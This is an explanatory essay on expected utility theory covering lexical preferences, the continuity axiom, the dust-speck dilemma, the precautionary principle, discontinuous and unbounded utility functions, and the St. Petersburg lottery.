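Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of the theorem without continuity in a paper he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1952 and published in 1954. An agent who satisfies the other axioms still ranks lotteries by expected utility, but each outcome has an ordered list of utilities instead of a single one. The agent averages each entry separately, then compares lotteries by their first entries, using each later entry only to break exact ties in the earlier ones. This rule, which also governs alphabetical order, is called *lexical priority*.

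Petra's lists have a torture entry followed by a speck entry.

| Option | Torture entry | Speck entry |
|---|---|---|
| no harm | 0 | 0 |
| one speck | 0 | −1 |
| 3^^^3 specks | 0 | −3^^^3 |
| a 10⁻¹³ chance of torture | −10⁻¹³ | 0 |
| a 10⁻¹³ chance of torture and one speck | −10⁻¹³ | −1 |

Given a choice between 3^^^3 specks and a 10⁻¹³ chance of torture, Petra first compares the torture entries, which are 0 and −10⁻¹³. Since 0 is higher, she chooses the specks, however many there are. The speck entry matters only when two options have exactly the same torture entry, as the last two in the table do. There, she prefers the one without the speck.

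These preferences are complete and transitive, like alphabetical order. They also satisfy independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the difference between them in every entry by the same factor. The first entry that differed therefore still differs in the same direction.

With finitely many outcomes, lists are enough. As in the earlier case of incomplete preferences, the changes in probability that Petra considers improvements form a convex cone. Because her preferences are complete, some flat surface through the origin has only improvements strictly on one side and only changes for the worse strictly on the other. That surface gives the first entry. If she satisfied continuity, she would be indifferent to every change within the surface. Without continuity, she may care about some of them, but then the same argument applies within the surface and gives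 the second entry. Each step reduces the dimension by one, so the list is finite.

Lists also solve the doctor's problem, because the three drugs now have first entries of −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001. Martin Smith suggests that we should take lexical priority to mean that headaches matter morally only once people have taken appropriate precautions against loss of life, rather than that one harm is infinitely worse than another.

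Nora had to reject ex ante Pareto, because ten trillion people would each prefer a 10⁻¹³ chance of torture to a certain speck. Petra avoids this problem if those people all share her preferences, since each of them then prefers the speck and choosing the specks is better for everyone. She can also add up harms across people, one entry at a time, and give every speck the same weight.

### Why the first entry decides almost everything

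Outside made-up examples, two options almost never have exactly the same chance of leading to torture. Suppose Petra is choosing between the play and the film. At the theatre she might meet someone who collects money for a human rights group, and at home she might read an article that moves her to write to a politician. One of these evenings will do slightly more to prevent torture. If she treats torture as infinitely worse than any minor loss, even a difference in the twentieth decimal place determines her choice, however much she would enjoy the play.

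The forum essay *VNM expected utility theory* observes that when two options look tied, such an agent should usually keep thinking until she finds a difference in the first entry. In the essay's example of an exception, she is bidding for socks in two online auctions that end at the same moment. If she can't tell by then which colour is better for her chance of immortality, she may as well pick the colour she likes.

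The essay sees this as favorable to the theorem, because the first entry behaves almost exactly like a VNM utility and is also unique up to a positive affine transformation. So an agent whose preferences violate continuity nearly always acts as if she maximized the expected value of a single function. But this is awkward for Petra, who thinks specks are bad, because the function that guides nearly all her choices gives them no weight.

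The essay also proposes a way to keep the axioms without condemning people like Petra, which is to read a VNM preference as a "strong" preference within a given context, meaning one comparable in size to the strongest preferences in that context. Someone may always choose green socks over red ones. If the only outcomes are socks and ice cream, this can be a strong preference, and she will accept a small risk of missing out on ice cream to get green socks. If the outcomes include immortality and human extinction, she won't give up any chance of immortality for green socks, so the theory describes her as indifferent between the colours, meaning only that she won't sacrifice anything important for the difference.

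Petra's strong preferences, in a context that includes torture, satisfy all four axioms. The proposal is a sensible guide to which choices the theorem describes, but not to what she should do. Every real choice slightly affects the chance of something terrible, so the large context is always the relevant one. If she treats a choice between socks as a small context anyway, she ignores a risk that should come first by her own ranking.

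### The case for continuity

The earlier example of crossing a street for a $10 bill suggests that few people act on a ranking like Petra's, but it doesn't prove that doing so would be irrational. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), ask whether someone is unreasonable to refuse such risks because she thinks they aren't worth taking. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* (2021), adds that people who cross the street may not think of the danger.

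A better argument concerns repeated choices. Suppose each crossing gains $10 and carries a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of death. Someone who refuses ten thousand times gives up $100,000 to avoid a total risk of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that a single refusal may be reasonable even if a general policy of refusing is not. Someone who puts survival in the first entry of a list can't use this answer. A one-in-a-million chance of death still lowers the first entry, so she would also refuse the ten thousand crossings as a package and has to defend the whole policy.

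Several philosophers have used this to object to absolute moral priorities, including Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in 2006 and Michael Huemer in 2010. Many people believe that no number of headaches is as bad as one death. Suppose a friend has a headache, and driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a 10⁻⁸ chance of a fatal accident. With deaths in the first entry and headaches in the second, the drive scores (−10⁻⁸, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1). Staying at home ranks higher, and would even if the drive could cure a billion headaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty for an absolute ban on killing innocent people, since very many acts have some chance of killing one. It suggests that such theories may simply need to explain how to rank acts under risk.

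One explanation is that people may ignore sufficiently small risks, which philosophers call *de minimis* risks. Chad Lee-Stronach proposed this in 2018, and Martin Smith builds it into the theory of lists. If the threshold is 2 × 10⁻⁸, the accident is ignored, so the drive scores (0, 0) and ranks above staying at home.

But the result now depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Smith gives the example of a pile of identical-looking painkillers, some of which are poisoned. Suppose there are a hundred million pills. If one is deadly, handing a friend a pill carries a 10⁻⁸ risk of death, which is small enough to ignore. If ten are deadly, the risk is 10⁻⁷, which is above the threshold. But one could also count each deadly pill as a separate outcome with a probability of 10⁻⁸, and then ignore all ten. One could do the same even if half the pills were poisoned, as long as the safe ones counted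 together as a single outcome. To fix this, Smith proposes measuring risk by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is.

Ignoring small risks also violates independence. Petra prefers a certain speck to certain torture, so independence requires her to prefer a 10⁻⁹ chance of a speck to a 10⁻⁹ chance of torture. If she ignores both chances, she is indifferent between them. Lists were attractive because they required giving up only continuity, but ignoring small risks means giving up independence too.

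### From easy cases to extreme ones

In 2001 Larry Temkin, who had already questioned transitivity on other grounds, argued that one can't reject continuity only where it seems implausible. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz report the argument, it concerns four claims:

- a large enough chance of a small gain makes up for the risk of a small loss (*continuity for easy cases*);
- the ranking of outcomes and lotteries is transitive;
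- replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good prize leaves the lottery equally good (*substitution*);
- no chance of a small gain makes up for any risk of a huge loss.

Temkin's example is a series of yearly incomes that starts above $1 million and falls a dollar at a time to zero. Most people would risk losing a dollar for a good enough chance of gaining one. But many well-off people would not risk losing everything for an extra dollar, whatever the odds. Temkin argued that these claims are inconsistent, and left the impression that transitivity caused the inconsistency.

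Temkin's proof was circular. He wrote each easy case as an equation, with the value of an income equal to the weighted average of the values of the incomes just above and below it. This assumes that the expected value of some real-valued function ranks the lotteries, and any agent who ranks lotteries that way already satisfies continuity in every case, easy or extreme.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found a better proof that uses no utilities. Take five outcomes, a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e, each slightly worse than the one before. Continuity for easy cases says that each of the middle three is exactly as good as some lottery between its neighbours. Suppose the chance of the better neighbour is always 0.9:

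b ∼ 0.9a + 0.1c

c ∼ 0.9b + 0.1d

d ∼ 0.9c + 0.1e

Substitution lets us replace d in the second line with the lottery in the third, and then replace c in the first line with the result. By transitivity,

b ∼ 0.9a + 0.09b + 0.009c + 0.001e.

So b is exactly as good as a lottery with a one-in-a-thousand chance of e, whose best outcome, a, is only slightly better than b. In a longer series, the worst outcome can be a disaster, and its chance is smaller but never zero.

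This isn't quite continuity, which requires a lottery between a and e alone. According to Stefánsson, K. K. Jensen showed in 2012 that the full axiom follows if one assumes independence. (This is not the Jensen whose 1967 version of continuity appeared earlier.) Two of the lines above are enough to see how. Substituting the second into the first gives

b ∼ 0.9a + 0.09b + 0.01d.

Both sides contain a 0.09 share of b. Independence lets us remove it, leaving b ∼ (90/91)a + (1/91)d. This lottery no longer includes c, and repeating the steps gives one that replaces d with e. The result shows only that an agent who satisfies the other axioms can't violate continuity across a long chain of outcomes without also violating it at some step within the chain.

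### Which claim should go?

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider giving up transitivity a "desperate measure" and look at the alternatives.

Someone who ranks outcomes by lists can deny that small steps ever lead to disaster. If a slight worsening affects only the less important entry, no series of them lowers the first one. But it seems an outcome could also be slightly worse in the more important respect. With incomes, it is hard to believe that losing one particular dollar belongs to a different category from losing the next. Some first entries do change abruptly, because a person is either alive or dead. But the chance of death still varies smoothly, and on this view the slightest difference in it outweighs everything else.

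Rejecting substitution looks more promising, since the Allais choices already cast doubt on it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine someone who finds $1,000 exactly as good as a 90% chance of $3,000. She might still prefer a 50% chance of that gamble to a 50% chance of $1,000, because neither option guarantees her any money. But this explanation depends on the large gap between $3,000 and nothing. A longer version of their proof substitutes only lotteries between neighbouring outcomes, where the gaps are tiny.

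They also show that substitution is not needed. Suppose easy continuity holds for lotteries as well as outcomes, and anything exactly as good as a slightly worse thing is itself slightly worse. Applying easy continuity to b, c and d, with d and e as the next steps down, makes c exactly as good as some lottery that risks the worst outcome. Since c is only slightly worse than b, so is that lottery. Applying easy continuity to a, b and the lottery then makes b exactly as good as a mixture of a and the lottery, and this mixture also risks the worst outcome.

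They choose to reject continuity for easy cases. Somewhere in the series, income drops from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. A person who is sure of a satisfactory life might refuse to risk an unsatisfactory one for a small improvement, even if the possible loss is also small. Because the border is vague, nobody can point to a step where easy continuity clearly fails, so it seems to hold at every step. They conclude that Temkin's argument is another sorites.

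Vagueness may explain why people accept every step, but it doesn't make the break easier to accept. Suppose pain of intensity 0.5 is the worst that Petra still counts as a lesser harm. She would then choose certain pain of 0.5 over a gamble that would almost certainly reduce it to 0.499 but had a one-in-a-trillion chance of raising it to 0.501. Nora's ranking also had a break between two similar pains, but it appeared only when huge numbers of people were suffering, while Petra's appears when one person chooses for herself.

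### Continuity without independence

Anyone unconvinced by independence may hope to escape all this. Stefánsson, who rejects the axiom on other grounds, closes off that route for people who want as much as possible of something that comes in small amounts, such as lifetime income. The argument ranks the outcomes from worst to best and has three premises:

- Each outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between its two neighbours.
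- *Downward trade-off*: if the worse prize in a lottery becomes one step worse, some increase in the chance of the better prize exactly makes up for it.
- Indifference is transitive.

By the first premise, the second-best outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the third-best. If we replace the third-best with the fourth-best, we can raise the chance of the best to compensate. Repeating this step down to the worst outcome shows that the second-best is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst. Adding a matching premise about making the better prize one step better gives the full continuity axiom.

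Downward trade-off is hard for Temkin's earner to deny. If the worse prize falls from $20,000 to $19,999, a slightly better chance of $1 million should make up for it. Stefánsson allows one way to avoid the conclusion, which is to limit the premise to non-catastrophic outcomes. The series of replacements then stops before it reaches catastrophe, so one can consistently refuse to risk catastrophe for a small gain.

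Stefánsson adds a less absolute possibility, *distance continuity*, on which a person accepts some risk of catastrophe only if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose there are ten outcomes and only the worst is catastrophic. She might accept a small risk of the worst for a chance to move from the third-worst to the best, but not from the second-best to the best.

This view is closer to what many people think than Petra's, but it requires giving up independence. Since continuity holds among the nine other outcomes, the second-best is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the third-worst. The third-worst is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the catastrophe. Independence lets us substitute that lottery for the third-worst outcome, so the second-best is exactly as good as a lottery between the best and the catastrophe, a risk this view was supposed to rule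 out. A person who keeps independence therefore can't let the size of the gain determine whether any chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

### The precautionary principle

The same dispute arises in environmental policy. Many environmental agreements contain some form of the *precautionary principle*, under which decision-makers should err on the side of caution when they face great uncertainty and possible catastrophe. No definition of the principle has general support. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2019) proved impossibility results for two plausible versions of it as a decision rule. These results show how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

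Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches responded in 2021 by representing the value of an outcome as a list of numbers. In the simplest case, the first number is −1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the second records ordinary costs and benefits. A government should then choose the policy with the lowest chance of catastrophe, and consider ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. This rule gives up continuity but keeps the other axioms, so it never recommends A over B, B over C and C over A.

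Critics also complained that the principle gives no guidance on how to divide resources among several possible catastrophes. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha 2023) extends the theory of lists to answer them, and proves results about which division is best. In the simple case where two catastrophes are equally bad, suppose the same money could lower the risk of one from 3% to 2% or the risk of the other from 3% to 2.9%. It should go to the first, because that prevents more catastrophes on average.

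According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stefánsson objected in 2024 that the theory is too sensitive to trivial differences when harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health. Suppose a government must decide whether to impose a lockdown, and counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its advisers agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 9,999, so a large enough economic benefit would justify staying open. Then one unreliable expert predicts one more patient, making 10,000. If the government gives that prediction any credence, however small, and a lockdown would remove the risk, no economic benefit can justify staying open.

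Making the threshold vague leads to a different problem. Each policy in a series could lead to one more patient than the previous one and bring in enough extra money to make up for it. If one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, each policy is better than the one before. But the last policy leads to a clear catastrophe, so it is worse than the first, and the preferences form a cycle. The government could avoid the cycle by declaring that neither of two neighbouring policies near the border is permissible, but then it might have no permissible choice.

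Steel, Bartha and DesRoches replied to the charge of excessive sensitivity in 2025. The objection has less force for harms that don't come in degrees, such as human extinction, though the probability of extinction does come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, whatever its theoretical problems, the theory may help decision-makers who have little information or computing power. That is plausible, because when estimates are too rough to show which of two policies makes a catastrophe more likely, the policies tie and ordinary costs and benefits decide between them. But more precise estimates would break those ties, and the government would then have to disregard the costs and benefits because of differences in risk it previously couldn't detect.

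## Must a utility function be continuous?

A utility function need not be continuous, that is, give similar outcomes similar utilities. An agent can satisfy all four axioms even if her utility jumps between two outcomes that are almost the same, because none of the axioms restricts how utility varies between similar outcomes. The belief that the function must be continuous comes from the name of the continuity axiom, which concerns small changes in probability.

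### Changes in probability and changes in outcomes

The mixture pA + (1−p)C has an expected utility of

pu(A) + (1−p)u(C) = u(C) + p[u(A) − u(C)].

The expected utility of a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is a straight line in p, running from u(C) to u(A). If A ≻ B ≻ C, the line passes through u(B), which is all the continuity axiom requires. The line depends only on u(A) and u(C), so it doesn't matter how u behaves between A and C, or whether any outcomes lie between them.

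Li explains the axiom as saying that a transition happens "smoothly, without sudden jumps". This is true as the probabilities change, but a reader could easily think it describes the utility function. Economists also use "continuity" for several different conditions. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, distinguish conditions that need a notion of nearness between options from *scalar continuity*, which needs one only for the weights in a mixture. The VNM axiom is of the scalar kind. MacIver's example of "discontinuous" preferences over lotteries, in *On the Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem, Part 1*, is someone who would accept no chance of destroying the world to get a kitten instead of a sandwich. This is Petra's objection to the axiom, and it doesn't involve jumps between similar outcomes.

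### Which outcomes are near each other?

£499.99 is clearly close to £500, but it is not obvious whether Nora's evening at a film is closer to an evening at a play or to an early night. Hosoya (2023) points out in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not require the outcomes to have a *topology*, the mathematical structure that determines when some outcomes get closer and closer to another. Even if they have one, the theorem implies nothing about whether the utility function is continuous. Alaoui and Penta (2022) also note in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure* that the axioms alone do not require it to be continuous.

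A utility function is continuous if it has no jumps, meaning that as outcomes approach a given outcome, their utilities approach that outcome's utility. On a finite list of separate outcomes, such as Nora's four evenings, no outcome can be approached through others on the list, so every function is continuous, whatever utilities it assigns. Fishburn sets this as an exercise in his 1970 book.

One could also call two outcomes near whenever the agent gives them similar utilities. Every utility function would then be continuous by definition.

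### A utility function with a jump

Let the outcomes be the numbers from 0 to 1, with the usual distance between them, and let

u(x) = x if x is below ½, and u(x) = x + 1 if x is ½ or more.

As x rises towards ½, its utility approaches 0.5, then jumps to 1.5. Fishburn uses almost the same function to illustrate a discontinuity. An agent who maximizes the expected value of this utility function satisfies the four axioms, as she would with any real-valued function.

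She prefers a larger number to a smaller one, just as she would if her utility were x, so only choices involving gambles can reveal the jump. A coin toss between 0 and 1 has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, while the utility of every sure outcome is either below 0.5 or at least 1.5. So she prefers the toss to any number below ½, and prefers ½ or any larger number to the toss. In economists' terms, the toss has no *certainty equivalent*, meaning a sure outcome that she considers exactly as good as the toss.

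This doesn't violate the continuity axiom, which starts with an outcome and asks for a probability that matches it. She always has one.

| Sure outcome | Utility | Equally good chance of 1 (otherwise 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 24.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 90% |

Every outcome has a matching probability, but no outcome matches a probability from 25% up to but not including 75%. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) draws the same distinction between an assumption that requires particular lotteries to exist and one that requires particular outcomes to exist.

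If more is always better, requiring a certainty equivalent for every lottery would rule out jumps in the utility function. Mixtures of two amounts have expected utilities that cover every value between the utilities of those amounts. The utilities of sure amounts would then have to cover every value too, and an increasing function that skips no values can't jump. *A Von Neumann–Morgenstern Representation Result without Weak Continuity Assumption* (Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper, 2011) reports that mathematicians including Kolmogorov and de Finetti derived continuous utility functions from assumptions like these in the 1930s. But the four axioms don't require certainty equivalents, and the paper describes that requirement as strong.

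### A debt with no part payments

Ravi has pawned his grandmother's ring and needs £500 by tonight to get it back. If he can't pay the full amount, the pawnbroker will sell it. The ring is worth £1,500 to Ravi, so paying the £500 leaves him £1,000 better off. Suppose he will have between £0 and £1,000 tonight, and that apart from the ring every pound matters equally to him. If x is the amount he has, in thousands of pounds, his utility is the function above.

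If Ravi has £400, he will swap it for a 30% chance of £500 and a 70% chance of nothing. The gamble pays only £150 on average, but its expected utility is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, which is more than the 0.4 he gets from keeping the money. If he has £500, he won't swap it for a 74% chance of £1,000. That gamble pays £740 on average, but its expected utility is 0.74 × 2 = 1.48, which is less than the 1.5 he gets from keeping the money. Both choices make sense for someone who wants the ring back.

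His expected utility is the average sum in thousands of pounds plus the probability that he will have at least £500. In *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008) studied the general form of this preference and found that adding the overall chances of reaching and missing a target to an expected utility is equivalent to using a utility function with a jump.

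Alaoui and Penta describe two attitudes people may have to a threshold between failure and success. Someone with *failure avoidance* will gamble to get out of any failure, even if the best she can win is barely a success. Someone with *success attachment* will gamble to avoid a failure, even if it is only barely a failure. Both gamble when failure is likely enough and play safe when success is likely enough. Alaoui and Penta prove that a person who maximizes expected utility can have both attitudes, as Ravi does, only if the utility function jumps at the threshold.

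In finance, *Non-Concave Utility Maximization with Transaction Costs* (2023) similarly models an investor whose utility jumps at a target level of wealth. She takes larger risks to reach the target, but reduces them when she has so little left that she might go bankrupt. Doubling the size of the jump makes her behave more like someone who cares only about reaching the target.

It is less clear how often people have such thresholds when no debt or rule creates one. Researchers often assume a threshold at zero, between losing and making money. In *No aspiration to win*, Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven tested for this threshold in two experiments and found no support for it. This counts against assuming that everyone's utility jumps at zero, but not against Ravi's jump at £500, which comes from the pawnbroker's terms.

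### What does force continuity?

In 1972 the economist Jean-Michel Grandmont studied a stronger condition. If two sequences of lotteries each approach a limit, and every lottery in the first is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in the second, then the limit of the first must be at least as good as the limit of the second. Herstein and Milnor had required something similar, but only when the weights in a mixture change. Grandmont's condition also applies when the prizes change.

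A sequence of lotteries can approach a limit because the prizes change. For example, £499 for certain, then £499.90, then £499.99 and so on approach £500 for certain. The probabilities can also change, so that a 1% chance of a prize, then a 0.1% chance, then a 0.01% chance and so on approach no chance at all, however large the prize. The formal definition covers both cases. Lotteries L₁, L₂, L₃, … approach L if, for every bounded continuous function on outcomes, its expected value under these lotteries approaches its expected value under L.

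Ravi violates the condition. He prefers a coin toss between £0 and £1,000 to receiving £499, £499.90, £499.99 or any later sum in the sequence. The condition requires him to consider the toss at least as good as £500, but he prefers £500. The same thing happens wherever a utility function jumps, because some mixture always has an expected utility inside the gap.

The condition also requires the utility function to be bounded. Suppose it has no upper bound, and let a and b be outcomes with utilities of 0 and 1. For each n, some outcome xₙ has a utility above 2ⁿ. A lottery that gives xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ, and otherwise gives a, has an expected utility above 1, so it is better than b. But as n grows, the probability of xₙ approaches zero, and these lotteries approach a for certain. If preferences respected limits, a would have to be at least as good as b, which it isn't. A similar argument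 rules out utilities with no lower bound.

Conversely, suppose u is continuous and bounded. When lotteries converge to a limit, the expected value of every such function converges too, by definition. The lotteries' expected utilities therefore approach the expected utility of their limit, so the preferences respect limits. Hosoya states that complete and transitive preferences satisfy independence and respect limits if and only if the expected value of some bounded, continuous function represents them.

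The condition also excludes anyone who uses Bernoulli's logarithm or Cramer's square root. Both functions are continuous, but neither is bounded when there is no limit to a person's wealth. Hosoya considers the condition too strong for standard applications and offers a weaker one. This one covers the outcomes with larger and larger regions, such as the sums from £½ to £2, from £⅓ to £3, from £¼ to £4 and so on, and requires preferences to respect limits only among lotteries whose prizes all lie in the same region. The prizes x₁, x₂, x₃, … eventually leave every region, so the argument for a ceiling no longer works. But a jump at £500 lies well inside some region, so Ravi violates the weaker condition too. Hosoya proves that, for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, independence and the weaker condition are together equivalent to having a continuous utility function, bounded or not.

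### Debreu's theorem for sure outcomes

A better-known theorem, which Debreu published in 1954, concerns only sure outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form an unbroken range, such as all the sums from £0 to £1,000 if money were infinitely divisible. If an agent's ranking of them is complete and transitive and respects limits of outcomes, then some continuous function ranks them as she does.

Ravi's ranking of sure sums meets these requirements because he always prefers more money, and the continuous function v(x) = x represents it. His function u also represents it but has a jump. Debreu's theorem guarantees only that at least one of the functions representing the ranking is continuous.

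For sure outcomes, only the order of the utilities matters, so we can close the gap in u by subtracting 1 from every utility above it. For lotteries, the new function would misrepresent his preferences, because it would make him indifferent between £500 and a coin toss between £0 and £1,000, when he prefers the £500. Only a positive affine transformation preserves all his preferences between lotteries, and it can stretch or shrink the gap but never close it.

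The gap can't be closed, even in a function that only has to rank sure outcomes, if another outcome falls inside it. Suppose Ravi could end up with no money and a good copy of the ring, and he ranks this below £500 but above any smaller sum. The copy is then better than £499, £499.90, £499.99 and so on, but worse than £500, the limit of those sums. His ranking of sure outcomes is no longer preserved in the limit, so no continuous function can represent it.

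### Does rationality require it?

Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper call Grandmont's condition "truly questionable from a normative viewpoint" and primarily technical. They find the continuity axiom more appealing because it concerns only mixtures of two given lotteries. Theorists have used Grandmont's stronger condition to extend expected utility to lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. Delbaen and colleagues show that for money it is enough to assume instead that moving probability to larger sums never makes a lottery worse, which is a weak form of stochastic dominance. The resulting utility functions can have jumps. Spinu and Wakker (2012) generalized this result, again without requiring continuity over outcomes.

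Fishburn's *Utility Theory* (1968) lists continuity among the simplifying assumptions that theorists make for practical reasons. One reason is that a continuous function has a maximum on any suitably limited set, such as the baskets of goods a shopper can afford. Without continuity, there may be no best option. For example, if a welfare payment stops for anyone who earns £500 or more, the best income might be the largest amount below £500, but no largest amount exists.

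In practice the answer is £499.99, because money comes in pennies. There are only 100,001 sums from £0 to £1,000, so every utility function on them is continuous. A continuous curve through Ravi's utilities could climb very steeply between £499.99 and £500, and it would imply the same choices between lotteries over whole pennies as a function with a jump there.

Whether Ravi violates the condition also depends on how we list his outcomes. If we list the money he has before he pays, £499.99 and £500 are close together. If we list what he has afterwards, they become £499.99 without the ring and no money with the ring, which aren't close. His utility is then the money he has left, in thousands of pounds, plus 1.5 if he has the ring, and this function has no jumps. His preferences are the same under both descriptions, so it would be odd to call them irrational under one and rational under the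 other.

A difference too small for Ravi to notice can still matter this much, because the pawnbroker counts the money. If Ravi doesn't know exactly how much he has, he faces a lottery, and its expected utility changes gradually with his estimate. Suppose the true sum is equally likely to be anywhere within £10 of his estimate. His chance of getting the ring back then rises steadily from zero at an estimate of £490 to certainty at £510.

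Continuity is therefore a modelling convenience, though not always a harmless one. Uyanik and Khan point to David Schmeidler's result that, apart from trivial cases, transitive and continuous preferences over an unbroken range of options must also be complete. A theorist who assumes continuity to simplify the mathematics may unintentionally rule out gaps like Nora's between the play and the phone call.

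### Continuity and the dust specks

An agent who satisfies the continuity axiom need not have a continuous utility function, and a continuous utility function need not favour one torture over enough dust specks, although people sometimes assume otherwise. Nora's utility is −h·n/(n + 1000), where h is the intensity of the harm and n is the number of people. It changes gradually with h, and n takes only whole-number values, so the function is continuous. It is also bounded, so it meets even Grandmont's condition, yet Nora prefers any number of specks to one torture.

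A jump in a utility function doesn't guarantee a preference for the specks either. Suppose Omar, whose utility is −h·n, subtracts an extra 1 from the utility of any world in which somebody suffers a harm of intensity 0.5 or more. His utility now jumps at intensity 0.5, and one torture has a utility of −2 instead of −1. He still prefers the torture once there are more than two trillion specks.

Continuity explains why Nora accepted part of the chain argument. A small enough reduction in everyone's pain barely changes her utility, so extra sufferers can outweigh it. But even with continuity, the reductions can still shrink so fast that the chain never reaches dust specks.

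## Must a utility function be bounded?

The theorem doesn't require a utility function to be bounded, meaning to have both a finite floor and a finite ceiling. Suppose Omar's utility for a world in which n people suffer a harm of intensity h is −h·n. His utility has no floor, because one more person could always suffer. Nora's utility never falls below −1. Both Omar and Nora satisfy the four axioms.

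The theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, though. If an agent also ranks lotteries with infinitely many outcomes and accepts one further weak condition, the axioms imply that her utility function is bounded.

### The St. Petersburg lottery

Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility function gives the coin game with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on a finite expected utility, but this fails if the prizes grow fast enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives a version with prizes of $10², $10⁴, $10⁸, $10¹⁶ and so on. With base-10 logarithms, their utilities are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so the expected utility is infinite and the paradox returns. The mathematician Karl Menger noticed in 1934 that one can choose such prizes for any utility function with no upper bound.

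So we can leave money out and state the prizes in utility. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Utility of prize | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 1 |

Call this lottery S. Its expected utility is infinite, although three times out of four the prize is worth 4 or less.

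An agent who ranks S by this infinite expectation violates continuity. Let a and b be outcomes with utilities 0 and 1, so that S ≻ b ≻ a. Continuity requires some p strictly between 0 and 1 at which pS + (1−p)a ∼ b. But the mixture has infinite expected utility for every such p, so she always prefers it to b. She also violates independence, which requires her to prefer S to a coin toss between S and a, since she prefers S to a. Both have the same infinite expected utility, so she is indifferent between them.

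With a ceiling, the lottery has a modest value. If no prize can be worth more than 1,024, the first ten prizes contribute 10 and the later ones together contribute 1, for a total of 11. Raising the ceiling to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, increases the total only to 101.

### Deriving a bound

However she values *S*, the agent can't keep both the axioms and her unbounded utility if she accepts the following condition. A lottery is at least as good as *a* when every possible outcome is at least as good as *a*, and at most as good as *a* when every possible outcome is at most as good as *a*.

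Suppose her preferences satisfy the four axioms over all lotteries, including those with infinitely many outcomes. These lotteries form a mixture set, so Herstein and Milnor's version of the theorem gives each lottery L a real number V(L) such that the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. The value of a sure outcome is its utility, and we can choose the scale so that V(a) = 0.

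Now suppose her utilities have no ceiling. Then for every n there is an outcome xₙ with a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and we can let S be the lottery that gives xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Split off the first m prizes:

S = ½x₁ + ¼x₂ + … + (1/2ᵐ)xₘ + (1/2ᵐ)Rₘ

where Rₘ is the lottery she still faces if the first m tosses all land tails. Each of the first m prizes contributes at least 1, so

V(S) ≥ m + V(Rₘ)/2ᵐ.

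Every prize in Rₘ is better than a, so by the condition V(Rₘ) is at least 0. Hence V(S) ≥ m. This holds for every m, but no real number is at least as large as every m, so her utilities must be bounded above. The same argument with bad outcomes shows that they must be bounded below.

### What the four axioms leave open

The forum essay *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains why the argument fails without the extra condition. The axioms involve only mixtures of finitely many lotteries, and no such mixture of finite lotteries produces S. An agent's preferences over finite lotteries therefore don't determine what S is worth to her.

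Suppose the prizes are worth exactly 2, 4, 8 and so on, and she values S at −5. Since S is an even chance of 2 or R₁, we have −5 = 1 + ½V(R₁), so R₁ is worth −12. She would rather have a, with a utility of 0, than a lottery whose worst prize is worth 4. This is absurd, but V still averages correctly over every finite mixture, so she satisfies all four axioms. (To extend her ranking to every infinite lottery at once, the essay uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that such a ranking exists without describing it.)

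The essay uses "extended von Neumann-Morgenstern hypothesis" for the claim that a rational agent maximizes expected utility over infinite lotteries as well as finite ones. Both this claim and Grandmont's condition on limits require bounded utility, but neither is part of the theorem.

### A ticket with no fair price

Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that a principle stronger than the extra condition has the same support as the independence axiom itself, which would give the condition more support than the apparent absurdity of violating it. In their example, Lin values every dollar equally and holds a ticket for the original game, with prizes in dollars. A game that stops after n tosses is worth n dollars to her, so the ticket is worth more than any finite sum. But the ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum, so it is worth less than anything she values above every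 finite sum, such as true love. Therefore, no outcome, real or imaginary, is exactly as good as the ticket.

A stranger in Long Beach offers Lin $100 to swap her ticket for one from a separate game with the same odds. The trip costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own is still undecided, and she values it above the $116 she would get by swapping, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same if the other ticket had paid a billion dollars.

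If Lin had foreseen this, she would have stayed at home, but another offer can exploit her foresight too. This time the stranger will come to her, announce what her own ticket has paid, and offer to swap that payout for a fresh ticket for a $100 fee. Lin knows that she will accept whatever the payout is, so she would pay $50 now to avoid the meeting, even though she could listen and refuse the swap for free.

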